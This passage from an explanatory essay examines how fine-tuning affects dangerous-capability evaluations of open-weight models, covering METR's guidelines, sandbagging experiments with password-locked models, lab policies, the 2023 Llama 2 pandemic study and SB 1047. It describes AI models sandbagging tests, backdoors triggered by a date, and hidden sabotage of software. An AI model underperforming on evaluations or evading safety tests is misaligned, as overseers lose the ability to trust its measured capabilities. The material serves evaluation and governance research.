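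*How far behind is open-source AI?* shows how to convert scores into a lag in months. For each open model that outscores every earlier open one, it finds the first closed model with the same score and counts the months between them. For instance, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. The longest lag was 9.8 months, when DeepSeek V3 matched Claude 3 Opus.

Training on the test task could distort these estimates. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can prepare more easily for public tests, so open models may look closer to the frontier than they are. Alternatively, the private tests may cover skills at which open models are worse. Giving open and closed models the same training would help separate these explanations,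 but outsiders can't freely fine-tune the leading closed models.

An adversary with enough skill and money can fine-tune the open model however they like but must use the closed one under its provider's restrictions, so the comparison relevant to them is unequal. Epoch AI's four-month gap corresponded to eight points on its index, or about two points a month. If the same rate held for some dangerous skill, fine-tuning that added four points to the open model would cut its lag from four months to two. The gap might shrink much more if the open model had been refusing the test questions, or hardly at all if it gained little from specialised training, as gpt-oss did on hacking tasks.

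A lag in months also doesn't show whether an open model is already dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page summarises an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates.

### Whether equal training is enough

One view is that a fair comparison must separate what the training revealed from what it conferred, because otherwise evaluators credit the model with what was in the training data. For example, in experiments by Maiwald and colleagues, a filtered protein model caught up with the unfiltered one only after training on the missing viral proteins. An evaluator who included those proteins in the equal training could conclude that filtering had made no difference, although filtering would still matter to an adversary who couldn't get them.

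The opposing view is that equal training is enough to compare models' risk, whether it reveals abilities or confers them. If every model gets the same data, the data alone can't explain why one does better than another. The better model may have known more at the start or may learn faster, but an adversary benefits either way. An evaluator who counted only revealed abilities would miss the danger of a model that is unusually easy to teach.

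For ranking the risks of different releases, the second view is more convincing, provided the data and budget resemble what an adversary could obtain. Different adversaries have different resources, however, so a single round of equal training may not be enough. Suppose two models get the following invented scores:

| Model | As released | After practice with no new subject knowledge | After training on specialist data |
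|---|---|---|---|
| D | 50% | 75% | 78% |
| E | 50% | 52% | 78% |

The models are equally useful to someone who has the specialist data, but D is much more useful to someone who doesn't. The middle column suggests that D already had most of the ability and that E had to learn it. But an evaluator can rank the models for each adversary from the scores alone, without deciding whether training revealed the ability or conferred it. Reporting only the last column would make the two releases look equally risky.

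## Which fine-tuned score counts toward a capability threshold

Training two models equally can show which is more dangerous, but a developer with a capability threshold has to decide whether a particular model has crossed it. If the model passes a test of dangerous ability only after testers fine-tune it, the developer needs a rule for whether the pass counts. METR proposed such a rule in 2024, in example guidelines for evaluators written mainly for testing a model's ability to work autonomously.

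### METR's three kinds of failure

METR wanted the score to reflect what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work, partly because anyone who obtains the weights can improve the model. But METR didn't want the evaluator to have to do all that work first.

An evaluator starts with practice tasks. They fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, give it good software, study why it fails and try to remove the causes. They then run it on separate test tasks and sort the remaining failures into three kinds.

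| Kind of failure | Example | How the evaluator scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: an easy fix exists and works on almost any task | The model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix it and rerun the task, or count the run as a success |
| Real: no obvious fix exists | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Count it as a failure, after trying to fix such problems on the practice tasks |
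| Tradeoff: an easy fix exists for this task but may do harm on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it uses up its token allowance | Either treat it as spurious, or fix the main types on the practice tasks and count the rest as failures |

Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 test tasks. Of its 60 failures, 25 are spurious, 10 are tradeoffs and 25 are real. Its score is 65 if the evaluator counts the tradeoffs as failures, and 75 if the evaluator treats them as spurious. If the developer's threshold is 70, the model reaches it only under the second method, and METR allows either.

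METR defines a spurious failure as one that a little training data, a better tool or a bug fix should correct, with the same fix working on nearly every kind of task. Typically, the model repeats the mistake, and an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot it. An evaluator can check all this without knowing what the model learned in pretraining.

METR's distinction between spurious and real failures is close to the one between revealing an ability and conferring it, but not identical. METR counts a failure as spurious when the model lacks a few generally useful facts, such as the current date or how its tools work, even though someone has to supply them. If the model has an ability but nobody can find a way to bring it out, the failure counts as real. In both cases the score depends on the effort needed to get the model to succeed, as it should under the argument from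 cost.

METR warned that it had not yet run a full evaluation this way, or checked by experiment that the three kinds of failure are distinct. OpenAI's test of gpt-oss suggests that they can be hard to tell apart. By METR's examples, the model's habit of giving up early on hacking tasks is a spurious failure or a tradeoff, so an evaluator could have counted some of those runs as successes. The failure looked easy to fix, but the extra training methods OpenAI tried barely raised the score.

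Refusals are the clearest case, and METR still wanted them counted separately when it reviewed the gpt-oss test in 2025.

### Guarding against inflated scores

A rule that turns failures into successes can overstate what a model can do. METR therefore says not to train the model on solutions to the test tasks. Evaluators should drop a task if they find evidence of memorised answers, such as long word-for-word quotations from a known solution. A surprisingly high score alone is not enough evidence. To keep evaluators from dismissing awkward successes as flukes, METR lets them change and rerun a task only if it has a clear bug or new human attempts show that it has become easier.

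Another warning sign is a much higher score on the practice tasks than on the test tasks. Suppose fine-tuning raises the practice score from 30% to 80% but the test score only from 30% to 45%. Most of the gain is specific to the practice tasks, and the lower figure better describes the model's general ability. But an adversary who wants help with one of those practice tasks gets a model that scores 80% on them. METR's preference for general improvements suits an evaluator who wants to know how capable a model is overall, but it can understate the danger from someone who has the weights and a single narrow aim.

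At the end of the evaluation, evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR does not expect them to rule out that another team would find one by trying 100 different strategies. With open weights, 100 teams could realistically try different strategies. If each team had an independent 2% chance of finding a large improvement, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 87%.

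### Limits on people and limits on models

Whether a fine-tuned pass should count depends on what the score is meant to limit. In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Joshua Clymer of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research distinguishes two purposes. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most that a person could get out of a model by fine-tuning it, prompting it or giving it tools. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates the most harm a model might do in use without being asked, if something in its situation sets off behaviour that it didn't show in tests. For example, a coding model might insert hidden flaws into a company's software. The main worry is sandbagging, where a model does worse on a test than it could and so looks safer than it is.

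When the purpose is to bound what a human adversary could do, the testers stand in for that adversary. Clymer would check whether they have at least as much labour and skill as the people they represent. A team of 100 full-time contractors, for instance, is probably larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists who might misuse the model. An adversary with the same resources could repeat whatever training the testers did, so the distinction between revealing and conferring a capability seems not to matter here, and a pass counts either way.

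Whether fine-tuning reveals or confers a capability does matter when the purpose is to bound what the model might do unprompted. A company that uses a model to write software won't train it to insert hidden flaws. If the testers' training taught the model to do this, their score applies only to their fine-tuned copy, but if the training revealed the ability, the company's model has it too.

Clymer gives the example of training a model to evade safety tests by behaving badly only when the date 2024 appears in its prompt. Even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could probably learn this, so success after such training would be weak evidence that a model could evade tests beforehand.

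The evaluator can avoid teaching the model the tested tasks by training it on different ones, but may then fail to reveal an ability the model already has. Suppose they randomly divide ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. If the model sandbags on only one task and that task is in the test half, training never corrects the behaviour. Using training tasks more like the test tasks makes it less likely that the evaluator will miss an ability, but more likely that the training will teach it.

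This problem affects high scores more than low ones. If a model still can't insert flaws after direct training to do so, the untrained version probably can't either. But the low score may instead reflect poor training. Clymer points out that AI agents on one set of research tasks checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. Training a model to copy human demonstrations could therefore make it perform worse than it would with its own methods.

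Open weights need both kinds of limit, since some people will modify the model and others will run it as released. Open weights also make the human limit harder to set. Clymer applies the comparison of labour and skill to fixed conditions. A developer who keeps the weights secure can repeat the test as fine-tuning methods improve, and add safeguards if the results get worse. After publishing the weights, a developer can still repeat the test but can't change the copies people already have. No team of testers can match all the research that others will later do on those copies.

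### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

METR suggested checking an evaluation by running it on a model whose hidden ability the evaluators already know. Researchers have built two main kinds of such models. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt et al., 2024) used password-locked models, which show the ability only when the prompt contains a password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes circuit-broken models, which researchers also train so that their internal activity differs when the password is missing. This should make the ability harder to recover.

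Felix Hofstätter and colleagues introduced the circuit-broken kind in *The Elicitation Game*. They compared three ways of recovering the hidden ability without the password: prompting, fine-tuning and steering, which means altering the model's internal activity while it runs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting worked on both kinds of model and steering failed. On code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's ability. They recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators can do it, because an evaluation that relies on prompts can miss an ability the model has.

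In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some with a hidden ability, and another team tried to identify which ones had it. Fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. Training that only removed refusals did not raise their scores, so a model trained never to refuse may still have a hidden ability.

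The same fine-tuning also improved models that were not sandbagging, two of which gained 10 points on a test. One sandbagging model gained about 35 points on a set of hacking challenges, although supplying its password raised its score by only 13. The other 22 points must have come from something besides the ability the researchers had hidden. At noughts and crosses, most models went from poor to nearly perfect play after one demonstration. Their opponent always made the same moves, so they only had to repeat the winning sequence from the demonstration.

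These experiments show that fine-tuning can reveal a hidden ability, but they don't show what it did to any ordinary model. Researchers can use the password to measure the ability before any fine-tuning, then compare that score with the fine-tuned one. An ordinary model has no password, so if fine-tuning raises its score from 40% to 60%, the gain might come from an ability it already had, greater familiarity with the test, or a new ability.

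Deliberate locks may also be unusually easy to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues say that their models differ from elicitation failures that might occur naturally, and Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that sandbags for its own reasons might resist training better than a deliberately locked one. Clymer adds that this kind of test can check recovery only up to a level that researchers have already seen the model reach.

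The unexplained 22 points count in full toward a threshold about human misuse, because an adversary who fine-tuned the model would get them too. But including them would badly mislead someone trying to measure how much the model had been sandbagging.

### The rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes close to a human-bounding rule. Under it, testers should approximate everything the adversary in OpenAI's threat model could extract, using the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses. They should adapt their tests to the access people will have, for example by fine-tuning the model if OpenAI will release the weights. The rule makes no exception for abilities that fine-tuning confers. It also doesn't specify a budget, and the researchers testing gpt-oss chose to assume a seven-figure one themselves.

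Under this rule, the same model could be below a threshold as a hosted service and above it as a download. OpenAI accordingly lists releasing weights and allowing fine-tuning among the changes that can require reassessing an existing model.

OpenAI deals with sandbagging separately. If a model is able and inclined to sandbag, testers must either find a method that overcomes it or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. Taylor and colleagues' experiments suggest that removing refusals would not be enough to overcome sandbagging.

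OpenAI treats the result of any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get from a model. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European legal requirements, repeats this and adds safety margins. OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule out that the model was. A low score after fine-tuning therefore doesn't automatically put a model below a threshold, although OpenAI did conclude that gpt-oss was below its High threshold.

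These rules may soon change. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. It was still using the framework in September, when, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra became its first model to reach Critical, the level above High, in cybersecurity.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the people a model might help in more detail but is less specific about testing. One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Another covers new kinds of weapons and a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model reaches this second threshold if such a team could use it in place of one of the few hundred specialists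 the team would otherwise need.

The millions of dollars are for the whole weapons programme, and Anthropic doesn't say how much of that the team might spend on fine-tuning. It also sets no rule for how far its own testers should fine-tune a model or when it could publish one. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, so these questions arise for it mainly if someone steals the weights. Its recommendations for the industry do cover stolen and modified weights.

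OpenAI and Anthropic both measure a model's help against a fixed baseline. OpenAI's biology threshold compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons compares it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline prevents each release from looking harmless because it is compared only with the one before. But both policies allow arguments about marginal risk. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk doesn't rise meaningfully. Anthropic requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust when such an argument plays a major part in a decision to proceed. Crossing a threshold, with or without fine-tuning, therefore doesn't always lead to the same response.

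Anthropic's earlier testing method included using 1% of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between the tested model and the threshold. In October 2024 the company replaced these figures with a general requirement to match the efforts expected of adversaries, because specific methods can quickly go out of date. Anthropic (2026) also acknowledges on its policy page that some of its earlier tests lacked basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best, so setting an amount of compute doesn't guarantee that testers use it well.

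A percentage of compute is also a poor measure of what an attacker can spend. If the 1% refers to training compute, it would be about $42,000 for gpt-oss-120b at the rental price assumed earlier, far less than the seven-figure budget of OpenAI's imagined adversary. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, it would be $10 million, even though the adversary might have no more money.

### Naming a budget and an actor

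A threshold could specify the attacker's resources. For example, a model might exceed the threshold if four engineers with public data, $100,000 of computing and three months could fine-tune it to give novices meaningful help with a known biological threat. Tse and colleagues have already sorted actors by their resources, so a developer could start from their categories.

Such a threshold would settle several of the problems above. A tradeoff failure would count as fixable if the four engineers could fix it for the task they cared about. Testers would stop when the budget ran out, so they wouldn't have to worry that unlimited training would eventually produce a pass. They also wouldn't need to decide whether the training had revealed an ability or conferred it.

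The example names both the people who modify the model and the people who use it, because a threshold for open weights needs to cover both. OpenAI's High threshold in biology is about novices, but its gpt-oss test assumed an adversary with skills and money that few novices have. These assumptions are compatible if a skilled group modifies the model and novices then download it or use it while working for the group. Testers might skip fine-tuning if the threshold mentioned only novices, and a threshold that mentioned only the skilled group would omit the people whose abilities the model would change most.

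The test should limit data separately from computing. Suppose the testers fine-tune a model on unpublished laboratory records and it passes after $500 of computing. If the four engineers couldn't get those records, the pass shouldn't count toward a threshold written for them, though a pass after training on public textbooks should. Testers therefore have to keep track of the knowledge their training supplied. This is partly a question of whether fine-tuning conferred the capability, but whether the score counts depends on who could have obtained the data.

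The date is the hardest term to set, because the cost of fine-tuning can fall after release. Suppose the necessary fine-tuning costs $800,000 when the developer publishes the weights, and the cost halves every six months. After 18 months it costs $100,000, and the model crosses a threshold that it was well below at release. The developer of a hosted model could respond then, but with open weights the developer would have to apply the threshold before release, using the cost it expects over some chosen period. If that period were two years, this model would be over the threshold at release.

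Nobody can forecast the rate of decline with much confidence. Anthropic gave up its sixfold buffer partly because it couldn't make confident predictions with its methods. Knowing whether an ability is probably latent can help with the forecast, but the threshold doesn't need to specify whether the ability is latent.

A threshold for what a model might do unprompted still depends on whether fine-tuning reveals a capability or confers it. A training budget can't replace that distinction, because no adversary is paying for training. Suppose a model succeeds at hiding flaws in software 5% of the time as released, and 70% of the time after training on 500 examples. If four engineers could have done that training, the 70% counts toward a threshold for misuse. For a threshold about sabotage by the unmodified model, 70% is the right figure if the training exposed sandbagging, but it overstates the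 risk if the training taught the skill.

Taylor and colleagues looked for a way to tell whether training had stopped a model from sandbagging or taught it a new skill. They hoped that removing sandbagging on one task would improve performance on others, while teaching a skill would help only with that skill. But training an ordinary model on a coding task raised its score on an unrelated reasoning test by 10 points, as much as training it on the reasoning test itself. Until someone finds a better method, a developer who gets a high score after direct training can assume that the model it plans to release already has the ability. This will sometimes mean holding back a harmless model. The alternative is to look for evidence in the model's training history.

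## A 2023 pandemic-risk study and the charge of overclaiming

Assuming a model already has a dangerous ability can be a sensible precaution, but it is different from showing that the model has it. In 2023, an experiment with Llama 2 started an argument about whether researchers who warned of AI-assisted pandemics had overlooked that difference.

### Seventeen people and two versions of Llama 2

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues recruited 17 people from the Boston area for *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (2023). The participants ranged from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, and they spent one to three hours trying to find out how someone could obtain the virus that caused the 1918 influenza pandemic. The researchers chose this virus partly because they thought it unlikely to cause a pandemic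 today.

Each participant questioned two versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 side by side, and could also search the web. "Base" was Meta's chat model, with its refusals intact. Other developers had fine-tuned "Spicy" to answer anything, for about $200, and the researchers had trained it further on virology papers, for about $20.

The researchers told participants to play terrorists who stated their intentions openly, and 11 of the 17 followed this instruction closely. A real terrorist would be more discreet, but the researchers wanted to imitate a future model with near-perfect safeguards, and they expected even Llama 2 to refuse a plainly malicious request.

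To score the results, the researchers privately listed the key information needed for several possible routes to the virus, then checked the chat logs against the list. Base almost always refused, and Spicy almost always tried to help. Nobody collected everything needed for any route, though one person came very close. All but one participant found Spicy much more helpful than Base. The researchers asked Spicy themselves about any item participants missed, and report that it could always supply the item if they asked the right question. But Spicy also made up facts and citations, which wasted a lot of the participants' time.

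The researchers concluded that publishing the weights of future, more capable models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic viruses, no matter how good the models' safeguards were at release. They did not say this of Llama 2, and they thought current models had arguably not reached the point where open release does more harm than good.

### The missing control group

The study had no group that used only the internet. Suppose a participant found eight of the ten items on the list with Spicy and a search engine. With the search engine alone, they might have found two items or all eight, so Spicy might have contributed six items or none. The researchers had compiled their list from online resources and scientific publications, so an expert could evidently find the information without a model, but they didn't measure how much of it a novice could find that way.

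Comparing Base with Spicy instead shows how much information the refusals blocked. Gopal and colleagues report that someone could get the same information from Base by laboriously crafting prompts to get around them, so removing the refusals probably revealed knowledge already in the weights. But this alone doesn't show that the model was dangerous, because revealing the knowledge added little risk if people could already find it with a quick search.

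Training on virology papers complicates the comparison further, because it might have conferred some of Spicy's capability. The researchers say that this training did not appreciably improve the model, but they published no comparison of Spicy with and without it. Four groups would have separated the possible effects: one with only the internet, one that also had Base, one with a version without refusals, and one with a version without refusals that was also trained on the papers. But with 17 participants, each group would have had only about four people.

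### The critics and the replies

In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the blogger 1a3orn checked the citations on biological risk in a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI and also examined the Llama 2 study. The blogger applied two tests. The "principle of substitution" requires evidence that people can't easily get the same information elsewhere. The "blocker principle" requires evidence that lack of this information is what stops people from making biological weapons. If information is only 0.1% of the difficulty, even a perfect tutor removes only 0.1% of it. None of the experiments 1a3orn examined had a group that used only search. Semafor reported in *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* that a number of AI researchers shared the essay on social media.

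Gopal and colleagues had anticipated the objection about substitution. They argued that a model explains complex material simply, gathers it in one place and helps people judge quickly whether a plan is feasible, not that the information was unobtainable elsewhere. 1a3orn responded by rewriting their passage with "Google search" in place of "language models", as if search engines had only just appeared. Few people would accept the rewritten passage as a case for banning search engines. The parody shows that convenience alone is a weak reason for a ban, but it doesn't show that a model that can explain the material adds as little as a search engine does.

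One of the study's authors later conceded online that a search-only group would have made the work more rigorous, and said the team had considered one and decided against it. The author also agreed that the study does not establish that current open models significantly increase the risk from non-experts, but maintained that future models would matter because they act as cheap experts. The author argued that sceptics who would not bet on language models having almost no effect on pharmaceutical research over the next three to ten years need to explain why weapons research would be different.

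1a3orn answered that closed models will also explain laboratory methods to anyone who phrases the question innocently, so restricting open models would achieve little. This argument compares open models with closed models instead of search engines. It depends on the assumption that providers can't tell an innocent question from a disguised one.

After critics suggested that the virology papers might have been the source of Spicy's information, the researchers revised the study to say that training on the papers had made no real difference. 1a3orn objected that no experiment in the study supported this, and added that if it were true, developers could safely publish models that had learned no virology, since fine-tuning on papers wouldn't teach it to them. That doesn't follow, because Llama 2 evidently knew much of the material already, so the papers had little to add, and $20 buys very little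 training, far less than O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models.

The essay's harshest charge was about Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had funded much of the research and many of the organisations citing it. 1a3orn wrote that either the missing control groups were an unfortunate oversight or the funder had paid for evidence that would support a ban. The funding pattern can't show which explanation is right, and the lack of a control group weakens a study regardless of who funded it.

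Commenters pointed out that the policy paper explicitly said it was not claiming that existing models were too dangerous to publish. Much of the quarrel arose because critics were asking for evidence about Llama 2 while defenders were making a forecast about its successors.

Kapoor and colleagues reached a similar verdict more calmly after applying their six-step framework for marginal risk to the study. They found that it identified the threat clearly and partly covered existing defences, but did not analyse the risk without open models, the risk they add, how hard that added risk would be to defend against, or its own assumptions. They judged six of the seven misuse studies they examined to be incomplete, and stressed that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed. But such a study can't show by itself that open models increase risk.

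The framework doesn't always favour release. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk from non-consensual sexualised images, because users could fine-tune open image models to depict a specific person. For a private individual, the likeness has to come from the training pictures. The clearest harm they found from open models therefore came partly from fine-tuning that conferred something the model lacked, cheaply enough for ordinary users.

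### Trials with an internet-only group

Early controlled trials supported the sceptics. In one, the research organisation RAND had 15 teams plan biological attacks, some with only the internet and some with a language model as well (described in Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, 2026). The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability, but the models dated from summer 2023. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review, concluded that the evidence available at the time did not support the popular concerns.

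Researchers have since run larger trials. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Gupta and colleagues, an Amazon-led team, had non-experts write attack plans.

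| Trial | Participants | Control group had | Result with AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Internet only | 5.2% completed the core laboratory tasks, against 6.6% of the control group |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Internet only | Answers 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| Gupta and colleagues | Non-experts with limited scientific training | Public tools, including a search engine | Confirmed improvement in radiological plans, but not in chemical, biological or nuclear ones |

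The laboratory result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The 5.2% and 6.6% completion rates are four people out of 77 and five out of 76. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of about 40% with models and 19% without, but the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so models could have hindered people slightly, had no effect or helped substantially. The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

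The models caused some of the failures. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reexamined the participants' conversations and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them finished, which suggested that most had failed at the manual work. But the reanalysis found that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked. The success rate at the manual stage could therefore have been as high as 41%, almost double the original 21%.

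Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. That is a good reason to expect current models to help more, though only a new trial could measure how much. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), scientists at SecureBio argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so society shouldn't rely on novices' inexperience for protection.

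Zhang and colleagues' computer-based trial found a much larger effect, but it measured answers, not laboratory work. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so participants weren't getting the most out of them. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. As 1a3orn had argued, publishing weights adds less risk if closed models already give novices this information.

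The attack-planning trial shows most clearly why a control group matters. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used a model, and they sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as highly as an expert's. This happened even in fields where Gupta and colleagues could not confirm that the model improved plans more than public tools did. Someone who saw only the model-assisted plans, as in the Llama 2 study, could easily have concluded that the model was responsible for their quality.

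None of the three trials set out to measure what malicious fine-tuning adds. For an open release, the control group should arguably have another open model as well as the internet, since both are already available. Reflection AI judged the release of Beam, its first open-weight model, on marginal risk. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with 12 other open models on biology tests and rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that the model does not materially add to the threat from comparable open models. This baseline was right, but the tests measured the models rather than people using them.

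Beam ranked eighth of 13 models on a test of routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. All 13 scored at least 43%, and 33% is enough to beat the median expert. The company cautions that such scores don't establish whether a model can improve anyone's work in a laboratory. Open models now clearly have extensive biological knowledge, and the 2023 forecast was right to that extent. No one has yet measured how much this knowledge helps a novice who already has the internet and last year's open models.

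### What overclaiming costs

Testers overclaim when they describe an ability as latent but their own fine-tuning data taught it to the model. METR's checks against inflated scores reduce this error. Testers also exaggerate the danger of an ability if any internet search would have found the same material, and including a comparison group with only internet access guards against this.

A false alarm can block a harmless release. Kapoor and colleagues list the benefits society would then lose, including competition, cheaper innovation and scientific research that needs access to weights. Safety research would suffer too, because most of the experiments on revealing and conferring abilities, including the Llama 2 study, depended on models with published weights. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh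 these benefits against the risk.

Overclaiming also leads people to spend money on the wrong safeguards. If Spicy's virology knowledge had come from the papers used in fine-tuning, a developer could have spent millions trying to remove virology from Llama 2 and found little to remove. Anyone with the papers could still have added it by fine-tuning. The money might have done more good if spent on controlling dangerous data or materials. 1a3orn compares this with nuclear weapons, where governments restrict refined uranium but not physics textbooks.

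The damage to trust is harder to measure. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, largely because it feared mass disinformation, and found no evidence of misuse during that time. This doesn't prove the fear was groundless, because the staged release may have helped prevent misuse. But people who remember several such episodes may dismiss the next warning, even if it is better founded. The reaction to the Llama 2 study suggests how this can happen, since its missing control group was used to argue that a whole field was producing propaganda.

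### The case for precaution

Defenders of precaution reply that the opposite mistake is worse. If a developer publishes a model's weights after wrongly concluding that it lacks a dangerous ability, nobody can recall them, whereas a developer that wrongly withholds the weights can publish them later.

Anthropic acted on similar reasoning in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft of the weights. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for these protections, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. According to Zhang and colleagues, one factor was a trial in which the model notably helped novices plan how to acquire biological weapons. They also note that previous such trials had been extremely small, with perhaps eight to ten participants. The result was therefore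 better evidence for caution than for any particular level of danger.

Anthropic gave up fairly little by being cautious. It still released the model, kept the weights private and could relax the protections if they proved unnecessary. A developer of open weights can't do the same, because users can strip out safeguards. Its cautious options are to delay the release, offer the model only as a hosted service or remove material from its training data. Both kinds of mistake are therefore more serious with open weights. The developer can't recall the weights if it misses a real danger, and it may give up the whole release over a false alarm.

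### When each error is worse

An example with invented figures shows how the balance can shift. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new open-weight model can be fine-tuned to a dangerous ability. Withholding the model loses $100 million of benefits if it is harmless. Releasing it causes $10 billion of added harm if the ability is real and nothing comparable is public, but only $200 million if a comparable open model is already available. The expected cost of releasing is the chance that the ability is real multiplied by the added harm, and the expected cost of withholding is the chance that the model is harmless multiplied by the lost benefits.

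| | Nothing comparable is public | A comparable open model is public |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of releasing | 5% × $10 billion = $500 million | 5% × $200 million = $10 million |
| Expected cost of withholding | 95% × $100 million = $95 million | 95% × $100 million = $95 million |
| Better decision | Withhold | Release |
| If testers overclaim and report a 50% chance | Developer withholds; no loss | Developer withholds; expected loss of $85 million |
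| If testers underclaim and report a 0.5% chance | Developer releases; expected loss of $405 million | Developer releases; no loss |

When no comparable model is public, underclaiming does serious damage, while overclaiming does no immediate damage because the developer should withhold the model anyway. When a comparable model is already available, underclaiming does no damage and overclaiming wastes $85 million. The precautionary argument is therefore strongest for models well ahead of everything else people can download.

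The $10 billion might be far too low. One alignment researcher has guessed online, with a lot of uncertainty, that publishing models able to help amateurs significantly with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 expected deaths a year, mostly from a slightly higher chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. If so, even a very small chance of danger would justify withholding the first model to reach this level of capability.

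Lost trust weakens the case for withholding. Suppose each false alarm makes people one percentage point less likely to heed a later, correct warning about a $10 billion danger. That adds $100 million to the cost of a false alarm, doubling it. In the first column, the chance of danger at which withholding becomes worthwhile then rises from about 1% to about 2%, so withholding is still clearly right at 5%.

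Better evidence can be worth more than either kind of caution. If a three-month delay cost $10 million and allowed a trial that settled the question, the expected cost in the first column would fall from $95 million to $10 million. In the second column, the trial would save nothing, because immediate release also has an expected cost of $10 million. Real trials, such as the one by Hong and colleagues, are much less conclusive, so a developer would gain less from them than in this example.

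Testers who know whether fine-tuning revealed or conferred the ability can make a first guess about which column applies, but trying the same training on an older public model is a better check.

A developer can also be cautious without overclaiming. Anthropic acted because the stakes were high and it could not rule out a danger, but it did not claim that the danger was real. Gopal and colleagues could have argued just as carefully from their results that removing Llama 2's refusals made it discuss a pandemic virus freely, that nobody knew whether this helped a person who had a search engine, and that developers should find out before publishing much more capable models.

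## Who answers for a modified model under California's SB 1047 and the EU AI Act

A developer who publishes a model may have no contact with the person who later modifies it and makes it dangerous. The law has to specify what each of them should have done to prevent the resulting harm. California's legislature tried two approaches in successive versions of SB 1047 in 2024, and the European Commission chose a third in 2025.

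### The March 2024 text of SB 1047

Senate Bill 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have regulated the largest AI models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) analyses the 20 March text, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) and models likely to perform about as well. A developer would have had to determine whether it could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability", meaning one that would make certain disasters significantly easier to cause. These disasters included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. A developer that couldn't rule this out would have had to add safeguards, and could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

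Under SB 1047, a capability counted even if it "would not manifest but for fine tuning" and other modifications by third-party experts. The word "manifest" suits a latent ability better than a new one, so a developer might have argued in court that an ability the experts had taught was never a capability of its own model. That argument would probably have failed, because the developer also had to consider what people could do with any "derivative model" based on the original, whether fine-tuning revealed the danger or conferred it.

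This is close to what the cost argument supports, except that the definition of a hazardous capability set no limit on the experts' budget. A developer would have had to rely on words such as "reasonably" and "unreasonable" to exclude capabilities that a model could gain only through a very expensive effort.

The definition also used an unusual baseline. It compared the difficulty of causing harm with the difficulty "without access to a covered model", which, read literally, means without any model of that size. The tenth such model could therefore count as hazardous even if nine equally capable ones were already public. Its developer would owe the same duties as the developer of the first, even though the tenth model might add almost no risk.

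### Objections and the August 2024 text

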